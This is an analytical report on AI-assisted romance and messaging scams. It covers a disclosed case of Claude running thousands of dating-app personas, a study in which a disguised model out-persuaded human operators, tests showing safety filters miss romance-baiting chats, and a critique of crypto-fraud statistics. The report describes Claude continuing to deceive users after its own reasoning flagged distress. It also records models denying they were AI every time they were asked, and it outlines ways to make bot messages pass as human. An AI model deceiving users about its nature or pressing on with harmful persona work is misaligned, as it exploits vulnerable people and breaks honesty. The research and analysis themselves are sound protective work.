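Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. That averages roughly 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day, and about 502 per persona, or 36 a day.

Both averages are slightly too high, because the numbers of people and personas are minimums. The underlying numbers probably also vary widely. On any dating app many users leave after a few messages, so those who stayed must have received far more than 94. A persona also talked with at least five people on average, and more if users chatted with several matches at once.

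How many human chatters this equals depends on how fast a person can work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) published an account by a reporter who worked as an operator on a sex-chat service, where men paid over $1 a message. The reporter calculated that the workload would fill an eight-hour day without breaks even if each message took only 30 seconds, which comes to 960 messages a day. Claude wrote about 168,600 messages a day across the apps, which would have taken 176 such workers, each working every day of the fortnight. With five-day weeks, the studio would have needed about 246.

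The result depends heavily on the assumed reply speed and shift length. Thirty seconds is very fast for someone who has to read a message, remember who is asking and compose an answer, but people in scam compounds often work much longer than eight hours.

| Time per message | Shift | Messages per worker per day | Workers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8 hours | 960 | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 8 hours | 480 | 351 |
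| 30 seconds | 14 hours | 1,680 | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 14 hours | 840 | 201 |

A rough check gives a similar answer. At Koorimannil's pace of about 100 chats a shift, 250 workers could have handled all 25,000 people even if everyone had been active every day, so fewer would have been enough in practice. Claude's output on these apps was therefore comparable to that of the roughly 260 chat workers in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues studied.

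The estimate of 200 people measures the volume of typing. It does not show that the studio dismissed that many people or would otherwise have hired them. Without a model, the studio might have run fewer personas and let them answer more slowly, and human writers might have sent fewer messages at better-chosen moments. Nothing in the case shows whether Claude's messages made users spend more than a person's would have.

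The studio still relied on people. If its full pool of profiles had the same ratio of personas to real workers as the feed, 4,700 personas would imply nearly 1,600 hired workers. The true number could be lower, since the apps may have shown the real profiles more often. Even so, the apps may have had more workers than the number of full-time chatters Claude replaced, though most would have been doing a few minutes of piecework at a time. 虎嗅网 argues that automating the chats changes the cost of deception, because one person can keep up only a few relationships in a day. The Web Flex operators' 300 profiles suggest that people could already exceed that limit, but a person still had to write or choose most of the messages.

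### Replies to people in distress

In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning, the text it generates before a reply, included statements that the conversation was causing harm. In some of these exchanges, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude still replied as the persona, as it did in effectively all the sampled exchanges.

The instructions resembled those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, which helps explain why Claude agreed to play someone else, but not why it continued after its reasoning had identified a problem. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges it sampled, so it is unclear how many of the 25,000 users this affected. It also does not quote the reasoning, so it is unclear whether Claude recognised that the user was being deceived or only that the user was vulnerable.

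A human operator might not have behaved better. Dana, an American woman who spent between $25,000 and $30,000, told ICIJ that a persona called "Patti" threatened to harm herself if Dana ended the relationship. Dana was grieving for a nephew at the time. But human workers can object to the work, and some leave. The Colombian model soon quit because she found the business sad. The studio did not lose Claude this way, and Claude's concern stayed in text that the user presumably never saw.

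### What carries over to investment fraud

GTG-15001 is good evidence that a model can keep up a very large number of friendly or romantic conversations for two weeks while sticking to a persona and a planned sequence of stages. The middle stage of romance baiting requires the same ability for longer. The instructions would need few changes, since a persona who avoids video calls and gradually becomes more affectionate would fit either fraud.

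The case provides much less evidence about extraction. A paid-messaging app earns money each time a user buys more coins to continue, so a persona succeeds by being pleasant to talk to. Investment fraud earns nothing from weeks of pleasant talk unless the target then hands over their savings, which someone who happily spends $20 on messages may still refuse to do.

There is also no figure for what the dating-app users spent. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic did not disclose losses, victims' ages or police reports, and did not name the studio. Spending cannot be calculated from the message count without the price per message and the size of any free allowance.

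People can lose large sums through paid messaging. Maria said she spent $61,141 on "Dan" and two other men. AmoLatina charged one credit for a minute of chat. At its bulk price of $399 for 1,000 credits, her money would have bought over 2,500 hours of chat, but she also paid for emails and videos, which cost 10 and 15 credits. Her loss resembles those in romance baiting, but it built up through small purchases, without one large decision to trust "Dan" with her savings.

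Date Bait is closer to investment fraud in this respect, because its victims made a series of growing payments and then faced an invented fee. In this operation, a chatbot greeted the men, but a human mentor took over to press them for money. OpenAI does not explain why. The scammers may not have trusted the software with a paying victim, may have thought that a man who had already paid was worth a worker's time, or may simply have kept the staff they had. The mentors used ChatGPT to write manipulative messages, so they evidently found its wording good enough at that stage.

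Unlike most investment fraudsters, the studio owned the apps it used. Every message passed through its own servers, so it could connect Claude to thousands of profiles without any messaging company noticing. A fraudster who uses WhatsApp or Telegram has to connect the model to accounts that those companies can close. Date Bait did this on Telegram for at least part of its conversations.

An operator could combine the two frauds. A dating app that charges for messages would identify lonely people willing to pay, and its records would show who stayed longest and who became suspicious. Investment fraudsters would find such a list valuable, but Anthropic reports no sign that this studio sold its users' details or tried to sell them investments.

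## A controlled comparison of a model and human operators

The dating apps show that a model can write to tens of thousands of people, but not whether people trust its messages more than a person's. Gressel and colleagues tested this by putting the same volunteers in touch with both a model and a human. They published the experiment at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference, along with interviews with scam insiders and a test of safety filters. The volunteers trusted the model more than the human, and 46 percent did what the model asked, compared with 18 percent for the human. Only 22 people finished the experiment, so the gap between those percentages is much less certain than it looks.

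### What insiders said about their work

The 145 insiders included smugglers, money launderers, compound managers and AI specialists as well as trafficked chat workers. The researchers spoke to them in their preferred languages, with interpreters where necessary, often at charities' secure premises. They also interviewed five victims recruited through a Chinese peer-support group.

The handover from chat workers to senior specialists appears to be standard practice. The paper's main text attributes this account to all 145 insiders, while an appendix counts 127 who reported it. "I do not know how they cheat the money," one worker said. The handover would make automation easier because an operator could use software for the chat and keep the same specialists to take the money.

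All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily in their operations, and 30 said they reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. They had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. CloudSeven could call the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, so its makers evidently expected some customers to be willing to use them.

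Workers routinely used ChatGPT to polish the tone of a draft, translate, and write a reply from a pasted chat history, much as the men who spoke to Reuters did. Their target languages included Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because "you can ask it to use different emotional tones". Workers also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. The researchers called a practice routine if at least three quarters of the 34 reported it.

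Fewer than 35 percent described attempts at automation. In these attempts, a model wrote many versions of a "wrong number" message, managers shared collections of instructions that had worked well, or one worker used generated replies to chat with several targets at once. One insider said bots sent the greetings and people took over when a target replied.

Nobody reported a model handling all of the trust-building alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access. Operators can also collect ransoms for captive workers, and one family paid $40,000 for a relative's release from Myanmar. But the interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expect falling API prices to remove the cost obstacle.

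The 34 out of 34 result comes from people whom charities and existing contacts could reach, some of whom may have worked in the same compounds. It is good evidence that ChatGPT was common, but weaker evidence that every compound used it. A follow-up by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era*, concludes from an investigation of insiders that models are increasing both the scale and the quality of messaging scams. Insiders can see the scale for themselves, but they can less easily judge whether the messages work better, especially if they never learn what a target paid.

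### A week with two partners

Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from the lead author's university in India and affiliated networks. Four took part only in a pilot. Of the 32 who started the main study, 10 withdrew, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. Most had a bachelor's or master's degree.

The volunteers believed that they were taking part in research on how people form relationships online and that both their partners were people. They agreed to chat with each partner on WhatsApp, in English and only by text, for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Each partner's persona was of the opposite sex to the volunteer, but the conversations stayed platonic. Volunteers received a small payment.

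The human partners came from the same university and, after six hours of training, chatted as part of their regular work. Both partners followed a plan that the researchers based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but each had a separate identity and topics.

The model played either Jairam, a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai, or Ananya, a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. Conversations in the first three days covered food, hobbies, childhood memories and work. On the fourth day, the persona reported a mild fever and a sore throat, which gave the volunteer a reason to be kind. On the fifth, the persona had recovered and mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the seventh, the persona asked the volunteer to download and review the app, a request that stood in for an investment. The human partner used a different pretext to ask the volunteer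 to install a puzzle game.

### Making software text like a person

People would soon spot a chatbot connected directly to WhatsApp, because it answers instantly in long, flawless paragraphs and never writes first. The researchers therefore built several programs around the model.

Each morning, one program assembled the model's instructions, which contained the persona's biography, the day's topics, a summary of each earlier day's chat and the last 20 messages. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the replies, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries and took over during outages. Another program split long replies into short bursts, dropped punctuation, added typing errors and waited, sometimes for minutes, before sending them. If a volunteer went quiet, a model checked whether they had said goodbye, and if not, the software could send a light message to restart the chat. The software stayed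 offline overnight.

A single sentence in the instructions, asking for realistic conversation "without revealing you're an AI", was enough to make the model conceal that it was one. The researchers also gave the same instructions to Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

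The software forgot one volunteer's name and reintroduced itself to someone it had been talking to, but the volunteers accepted excuses such as "I am so forgetful today". Some suspected it was AI because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to find something obvious once you know it. That may explain why the volunteers felt sure afterwards, but not why they were right, because nobody had yet told them which partner was the model. The two partners must have seemed different in some way. Before the reveal, the volunteers had either missed the signs or not cared enough to act on them, and fraud victims get no such announcement to prompt them to reconsider.

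### Higher trust, but in what

After the seventh day, each volunteer rated both partners from 1 to 5 on statements from three established questionnaires. Some were about reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise. Others were about whether the volunteer could confide in the partner, felt connected to them or felt less lonely after talking to them. The researchers averaged the results into an overall trust score.

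The model scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The average gap was 0.64 times the standard deviation of the volunteers' individual gaps. The paper calls this figure r, normally the symbol for a correlation, but it behaves like Cohen's d, which measures the size of a difference. With 22 people, the figure's 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.1, so the true difference could be small or very large.

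The model's clearest lead was in emotional trust (p = 0.004). It also led on connection (p = 0.020), but its leads on reliability (p = 0.076) and trust in online communication (p = 0.085) could more easily be due to chance. The volunteers may have found Jairam a better listener without being much surer that he would keep a promise. Both impressions could help a fraudster, but people presumably also need to think someone is reliable before they send their savings to an unfamiliar website.

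### Ten people against four

About 10 of the 22 volunteers (46 percent) did what the model asked, and about 4 (18 percent) did what the human asked, a gap of six people. If these had been two separate groups of 22, the 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about zero to just over 50 percentage points.

However, the same people received both requests, so the right calculation depends on how many of them agreed to both. Only the people who accepted one request and refused the other provide evidence about which partner was more persuasive. If the two requests were equally effective, those people should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The paper does not report how many people accepted both requests, but only five numbers are possible.

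| Accepted both | Accepted only the model's request | Accepted only the human's request | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 15% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 18% |

The paper calls the model's compliance rate "significantly higher" but reports no significance test. The difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the model. The researchers have the individual answers, so they could run the test and report the result.

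Some readers have treated the percentages as much stronger evidence than they are. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) treats them as direct proof that AI is now better than people at winning a target's trust over time and getting them to comply. The text of WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) is more careful than its headline, saying that the chatbot did better than the experiment's human "scammers" by some measures.

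### Why the model may have done better

Volunteers described the model as kind and attentive. One called the female persona "a very good listener" who was interested in everything, and another found the male one "almost addictive". Volunteers sent about 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the model and the rest to the human.

The difference could have come from the model's wording or from its availability. The model could answer within minutes and restart a lapsed conversation, while the human partners fitted the task into a working day. If only a few people played the human role, one dull or busy partner could also have lowered several volunteers' scores. Workers in a compound sit at their desks for 12 hours or more and face punishment if they lose a target, so they are probably much more attentive than a university employee, even if each handles dozens of targets.

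The researchers acknowledge that their human partners lacked a real scammer's experience and desperation, and probably performed worse than a criminal group's workers would. This makes it less likely that the model would beat a practised scammer by the same margin. But Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o are already old, and an operator could use a better model.

The use of different apps also makes the compliance figures harder to interpret. A productivity app may appeal to more people than a puzzle game, particularly among busy graduates. The model had also prepared volunteers for the request two days earlier by mentioning the friend who was working on the app. If the researchers had swapped the apps for half the volunteers, they could have separated the effect of the partner from that of the request.

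### From a free app to a life's savings

The app was real, harmless and available from an ordinary app store. Deleting it was easier than recovering $50,000 sent in cryptocurrency. The researchers acknowledge this difference and say their 46 percent figure reflects practical trust and does not predict financial loss.

People also resist large requests in ways that they don't resist a request to install an app. One of the five victims refused to invest for a long time and said clearly that it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for causing discomfort, then suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account. Later he talked about moving to the same city and building a life together. The experiment did not test whether a model could overcome that sort of refusal.

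The volunteers also had more reason than a fraud victim would to trust both partners. According to the longer December 2025 version of the paper by Gressel and colleagues, the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. A volunteer who was asked to try an app could reasonably assume that a university had approved it. This probably raised compliance with both partners, but it doesn't explain why the model did better than the human.

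The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, while most people who get a text from a stranger can ignore it. The researchers say they therefore could not measure how well a model holds someone's interest at the start, when many targets drop out. They attribute the 10 withdrawals to lack of time or interest, but an operator would count those people as failures. If none of the 10 would have installed either app, the compliance rates among all 32 people who started would fall to about 31 and 13 percent.

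Operators choose whom to pursue, whereas the study used volunteers. The researchers argue that these volunteers were probably better with technology than typical victims, so a model that deceived them might do even better against more vulnerable people. This is plausible, but it is less informative about how the model compares with a human operator, because vulnerable people may be easier for both to deceive.

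A week is also much shorter than most romance-baiting conversations. The researchers respond that a model only has to build trust until a specialist takes over. But that handover often comes after weeks or months. By then the model would have to draw on a much longer history than seven daily summaries, and the target would have had more chances to ask for a video call.

Ethical constraints explain most of these gaps. The university's review board approved the deception on the grounds that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, and that telling volunteers in advance would have defeated the study's purpose. The researchers screened people for severe distress, ran automatic keyword alerts, read the chats twice a day and had a procedure for stopping a conversation and referring someone to counselling. Afterwards they explained the deception and let volunteers delete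 their data. They report no cases of distress, though one person wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". They kept the study to a week partly to avoid deeper attachments, which a longer test of romance baiting would need to create.

They also withheld the software's code and full instructions so that criminals could not reuse them. This is sensible, but another team would have to rebuild the system before repeating the experiment with more people.

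### Why the safety filters missed friendly conversation

The researchers also tested three text filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They considered it unethical to send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, with 30 to 50 turns a day. These covered only first contact and trust-building. Three experts on this type of fraud checked 40 percent of them for realism. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote tax scam dialogues, e-commerce scam dialogues and ordinary chats.

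If a filter objected to any message, the researchers counted the whole dialogue as flagged.

| Type of dialogue (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

According to the paper's summary, the filters detected 0.0 percent of the romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of them, but the researchers inspected these and judged every one a false alarm. In one, the filter labelled a joke about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Many of these errors probably occurred because the dialogues were long, with each giving the filter between 210 and 350 chances to make a mistake.

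OpenAI's and Google's filters missed every kind of scam, which is unsurprising because they look mainly for abuse, such as threats and hate speech. Llama Guard has categories that cover fraud, and it did well on messages containing a false tax demand or a request to return an overpayment. Early romance-baiting messages contain nothing so obvious. The playbook has lines such as "Please put down your phone now and eat properly", which a real partner might also send. The message is fraudulent because the sender is using a false identity and intends to steal, and neither fact appears in the text.

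A filter strict enough to catch these dialogues would therefore also flag many conversations between real friends. The test shows that screening single messages does not work here, but a provider can also examine an account's wider activity, as OpenAI did with the networks in Cambodia. Because GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of every conversation, the test is weak evidence of how often real scam chats contain something more suspicious.

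The researchers suggest analysing whole conversations for signs of fraud, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This could help where one model handles every stage of the scam. But they also expect human specialists to keep handling the money, in which case the model's provider might see only the intimacy. They also suggest that people test a suspicious conversation partner with counting or spatial puzzles that are hard for models, though the puzzles would need updating as models improve.

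### Larger experiments with smaller stakes

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on far more people, though without a week of building friendship first. They recruited 1,242 people for a quiz that paid for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with a human and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each trying to steer them to a chosen answer. The humans earned money when they succeeded. When the chosen answer was wrong, people followed Claude 45.7 percent of the time and the human 35.4 percent. Each group had 354 quiz takers, so this gap is far better established than the earlier one between 10 people and 4.

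Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Across true and false answers combined, it started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost roughly a point with each question after that, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. A persona's influence might decline in the same way over a long fraud if the target caught it in a lie. But a fake trading platform keeps supplying evidence that the persona was right, so the decline may not occur there.

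An experiment at Google DeepMind was closer to an investment pitch. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told participants that they were testing an investment platform and had them divide an imaginary sum between two invented funds. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one fund, while a comparison group read cards that favoured one. Participants then received a small bonus, $1 in the United States, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. Among those who had chatted with a model instructed to manipulate them, 62 percent staked some of the bonus, compared with 52 percent of those who had read the cards.

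The figure was 60 percent when the model had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive, so the manipulative tactics added little, if anything, to the effect of the conversation. The experiment compared the model with cards, so it doesn't show whether a human salesperson would have done better or worse. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't test romance, and they caution that results from one subject or country may not apply to another.

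In an earlier simulation, reported in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, participants put 22 percent more money into scams whose materials had been improved with AI than into conventional scams. The simulation tested the sales material, which a victim of romance baiting sees only after someone has won their trust.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested people closer to the usual targets of fraud. They sent 268 AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers in California, of whom 12 clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The study had no human-written emails for comparison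 and, like the experiments with automated phone calls, ended well before anyone could lose money.

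## Whether AI-assisted frauds take more money

None of these experiments measured what real victims lose, so people who argue that AI makes fraud more profitable often cite payment data. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scams linked to AI took 4.5 times as much money as other scams. Its competitor TRM Labs, which traced the payments of 007TG's customers, reported a 500 percent rise in AI-enabled scams. These figures often appear beside very large totals for all cryptocurrency fraud, most of which has no recorded connection with AI.

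### Three totals for 2025

The FBI received 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $11.366 billion, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). That was over half of the $20.877 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI. According to Coinlive, about $658.7 million of the losses in those complaints involved cryptocurrency, or 6 percent of all reported cryptocurrency losses.

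Chainalysis' $17 billion is a forecast of the total scam payments it will eventually identify for 2025. In its January 2026 chapter on scams, which Asia Times republished, it reported that scam addresses received at least $14 billion that year. Chainalysis keeps identifying addresses after a year ends, and its annual estimates have grown by an average of 24 percent between reporting periods. Adding 24 percent to $14 billion gives about $17.4 billion. In June 2026 the confirmed figure was still at least $14 billion, according to AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale*.

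The headline of *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) nevertheless describes the $17 billion as already stolen. TechRepublic's headline goes further and attributes all of it to "AI-powered" scams.

TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives the highest total, $35 billion. TRM had verified $23 billion of this as fraud. The other $12 billion came from complaints by the public, including those on Chainabuse, a reporting site that TRM runs.

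| Source | Total for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | $11.4 billion | Losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency |
| Chainalysis | At least $14 billion, projected to exceed $17 billion | Payments to addresses it has linked to scams |
| TRM Labs | $35 billion | Payments to verified fraud addresses, plus addresses in public complaints |

### Why the totals differ

The FBI's figure covers people who complained to an American agency, while the tracing firms count payments from anywhere in the world. TRM's total includes about $800 million sent to Treasure NFT, a scheme that spread mainly in India and Pakistan. It was one of the pyramid and Ponzi schemes that together received $6.1 billion. Such schemes pay earlier investors with later investors' money, so the payments they receive can exceed what their victims lose overall.

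Many victims never report the fraud. The Consumer Federation of America adjusted the FBI's figures for this and estimated losses of $80.7 billion for cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the reported losses, so the federation appears to have used the same multiplier for each. The adjustment therefore can't show whether victims are more or less likely to report a fraud that used AI.

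Thomson Reuters attributes the gap between the FBI's figures and those of the tracing firms to the difference between what victims report and what investigators can prove on a blockchain. That is broadly right, but its example mistakenly gives the FBI's 2024 figure for cryptocurrency scams as $16.6 billion, which was the total for all internet crime. The FBI's figure for cryptocurrency losses was about $9.3 billion, slightly below Chainalysis' first estimate for that year, while $16.6 billion would be 67 percent above it.

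The tracing firms also disagree with each other, and TRM's figure for verified fraud alone is $9 billion higher than Chainalysis' confirmed total. Each firm has to decide which addresses belong to a scam and how much evidence it needs. Chainalysis' estimates of illegal activity include both addresses it has tied to crime by direct evidence and suspected addresses it labels by rules of thumb. TRM adds addresses from complaints it hasn't verified. Nobody outside the firms can tell how far their lists overlap.

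Later discoveries can change these figures substantially. In Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), the estimate for all illegal cryptocurrency activity in 2023 rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. The 2024 scam total also rose, from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. The $14 billion for 2025 is 41 percent more than the earlier 2024 figure but only 17 percent more than the revised one. A writer who used the earlier figure could attribute to AI an increase that came largely from better detection.

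### What Chainalysis counted as an AI scam

Some sellers of AI tools take payment in cryptocurrency, often through Telegram. Chainalysis looked for payments from scam operations to Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Operations with such a payment took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for those without a visible payment. This ratio compares revenue, although people sometimes describe it as a difference in profit.

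The result doesn't isolate language models, because an operation that bought only face-swapping software also counts as an AI scam. An operation whose workers paste messages into the free version of ChatGPT, as Duncan Okindo did in KK Park, falls into the group without AI. Chainalysis acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which it can't see. If nearly every compound uses ChatGPT, as the insiders' accounts suggest, both groups consist mostly of AI users and differ mainly in whether they bought specialised tools with traceable money. The comparison would then understate any benefit from AI.

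But the method is also more likely to link large operations to AI sellers. A group with hundreds of addresses and thousands of transactions gives Chainalysis more chances to find a payment to a seller than a group with one address. This may explain some of the difference in takings.

Chainalysis reported that AI-linked scam operations received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for other operations, and had a median daily revenue of $4,838, compared with $518. It concluded from the number of transfers that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, and from the amounts that AI makes scams more persuasive. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked operations and $133 for the others. This calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI-linked operations received many more payments of about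 the same size. More persuasive messages could have produced the extra payments by winning over more targets, but so could more staff, more phone numbers or a bigger advertising budget.

Chainalysis made similar comparisons for two other purchases. Scams that used phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake websites, were 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. These differences are more likely to come from who buys the kits and accounts than from the products themselves. Serious criminal businesses buy them, while the comparison group includes a great many scams that took hardly any money. Some of the kits probably cost under $500, and almost every scammer would buy one if it multiplied their income by 688. The same reasoning applies to the much smaller figure for AI.

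### The same gap with no effect from AI

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 16 of 100 scam operations are large and take $5 million each, and the other 84 are small and take $500,000 each. AI tools don't change how much any of them takes. The large operations have money to spend, so 12 of the 16 buy the tools, but only 8 of the 84 small ones do.

| | Large operations | Small operations | Total takings | Average takings |
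|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI tools | 12 | 8 | $64 million | $3.2 million |
| Did not buy them | 4 | 76 | $58 million | $725,000 |

Operations that bought the tools take 4.4 times as much on average as those that didn't, almost exactly the gap that Chainalysis found. A large operation takes $5 million and a small one $500,000, with or without the tools, so the whole difference comes from large operations being more likely to have bought them.

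The example shows that Chainalysis' averages would look much the same whether AI helped a great deal or not at all. AI could still have an effect, since real tools could have raised the takings of both kinds of operation. Comparing operations of similar size would reduce the problem, but large operations may also have better managers, more workers or richer targets. Gressel and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each volunteer with both a model and a human.

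Whether losses in AI-related complaints to the FBI look large depends on the comparison group. Complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all internet crime, which includes many small losses. But the average for complaints involving cryptocurrency is higher, at about $62,600. Neither comparison shows how much the same criminals would have taken without AI.

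### What rose by 500 percent

TRM Labs reported in January 2026 that "AI-enabled scam activity" had risen by roughly 500 percent over the past year. The report did not define an AI-enabled scam or specify whether the activity meant reports, operations or money. TRM repeated the figure that April in *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud*, which defines AI-enabled fraud broadly, as scams and financial crimes that use AI to automate, personalise or expand deception, but still doesn't specify what rose.

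The nearest published basis for the 500 percent figure is in TRM Labs' *AI-enabled Fraud*. Reports to Chainabuse of scams that used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) rose by 456 percent in the year to April 2025, after rising by 78 percent in the previous 12 months. The 500 percent figure may be an updated or rounded version of the 456 percent figure. In 2025 testimony to Congress, Redbord, TRM's head of policy, described Chainabuse as one of the firm's two sources on AI-enabled crime, the other being its own investigations.

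If that is the origin, the figure measures the increase in reports by members of the public from the previous year. It doesn't compare scams with and without AI, or measure how much money either kind took. TRM also gives no starting number, so a 500 percent increase could mean a rise from 20 reports to 120 or from 2,000 to 12,000.

People reported deepfakes to Chainabuse more often than any other type of AI scam, particularly videos in which a fake Elon Musk promised to double viewers' bitcoin. Viewers can sometimes recognise a deepfake because it looks strange, but a fluent text message shows little sign that a language model wrote it. The reports are therefore a poor guide to the use of language models, and probably miss most of the translation and message-writing in scam compounds. They can also increase simply because more people have heard of deepfakes or know about the website.

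TRM Labs explained its counting in more detail in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (August 2026). References to AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022, but only about half of that growth came from scams that used AI. The rest came from victims who mentioned using tools such as ChatGPT to check a scam they had already encountered.

Even the narrower measure, which rose about 13-fold, includes scams that only advertise AI. TRM found that 17 percent of cryptocurrency scams with active websites claimed to sell AI products, such as automatic trading programs. A fake trading robot needs no AI, because the fraudster invents its profits. Changing "forex trading" to "AI trading" on an old website can therefore add to the measured increase without changing how the fraud works.

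TRM itself warns that a roughly 400-fold jump in reported losses from AI scams between the first and second quarters of 2026 rests on very few cases and one unusually large report. It also says that many victims never realise AI was involved, which lowers its count. These problems make it hard to treat any of the growth rates as a measure of uplift.

Both firms have a commercial interest in alarming figures. Chainalysis sells tracing software, and its chapter on scams recommends one of its own fraud-detection products by name. Redbord cited the 500 percent rise in a Fortune (2026) article about TRM's funding, calling it a "civilization-level threat", and said TRM was building the company "for that moment". *TRM Labs valuation doubles to $2 billion* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by September investors valued TRM at $2 billion, twice its earlier valuation, as it expanded its AI services. This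 commercial interest is a reason to want the definitions and underlying numbers before relying on a percentage, but it doesn't make the figures false, and few others have comparable payment data.

### More AI and less money

TRM's estimate of the money sent to fraud schemes fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, the year in which it reported the 500 percent rise. If AI-enabled scams took six times as much money as before, either they took very little in 2024 or they replaced other scams. If they had taken 1 percent of the 2024 total, a sixfold rise would have added only about $1.9 billion. If they had taken 10 percent, they would have reached $22.8 billion in 2025, and all other fraud would have had to fall by almost two thirds, from $34.2 billion to $12.2 billion.

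The fall in losses is good evidence that the 500 percent figure does not represent growth in the total amount stolen, but AI may still help fraudsters. Police raids or bank warnings might have reduced losses further if fraudsters had not used AI, and operators who switched to AI may have taken business from those who did not.

The fall may not be real. TRM warns against reading it as a decline in fraud, because victims often report weeks or months later and investigators keep finding new addresses. If its 2025 total grew by 21 percent, as Chainalysis' 2024 total did, it would exceed $42 billion. TRM's totals for the same year also differ by more than the fall itself. Its April 2026 page put scams at about $30 billion, and its August report returned to $35 billion.

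The average loss does not show a clear trend either. *Crypto Scam Statistics 2026* (Stone, 2026) reports that complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48 percent in 2025, while losses rose by 25 percent, to $7.228 billion. The average reported loss therefore fell by about 16 percent, to roughly $117,000. AI may be helping fraudsters take smaller sums from more people, or people with smaller losses may have become more willing to complain.

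By contrast, Chainalysis found that the average individual payment rose from $782 to $2,764. If these averages cover the same payments as its annual totals, the number of payments fell from about 15 million to about 5 million. That drop would be evidence against the idea that AI enabled scammers to reach far more paying victims in 2025, although one victim can make many payments.

### Records that could isolate the effect

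Chainalysis could learn more from its existing data by checking when each operation first paid an AI seller. It could then compare the change in takings after that date with the change over the same months at a similar operation that bought the tools later. Suppose the first operation's takings rose from $100,000 to $150,000 a month, while the later buyer's rose from $100,000 to $140,000. By this comparison, the tools would account for about $10,000 of the first operation's $50,000 monthly increase.

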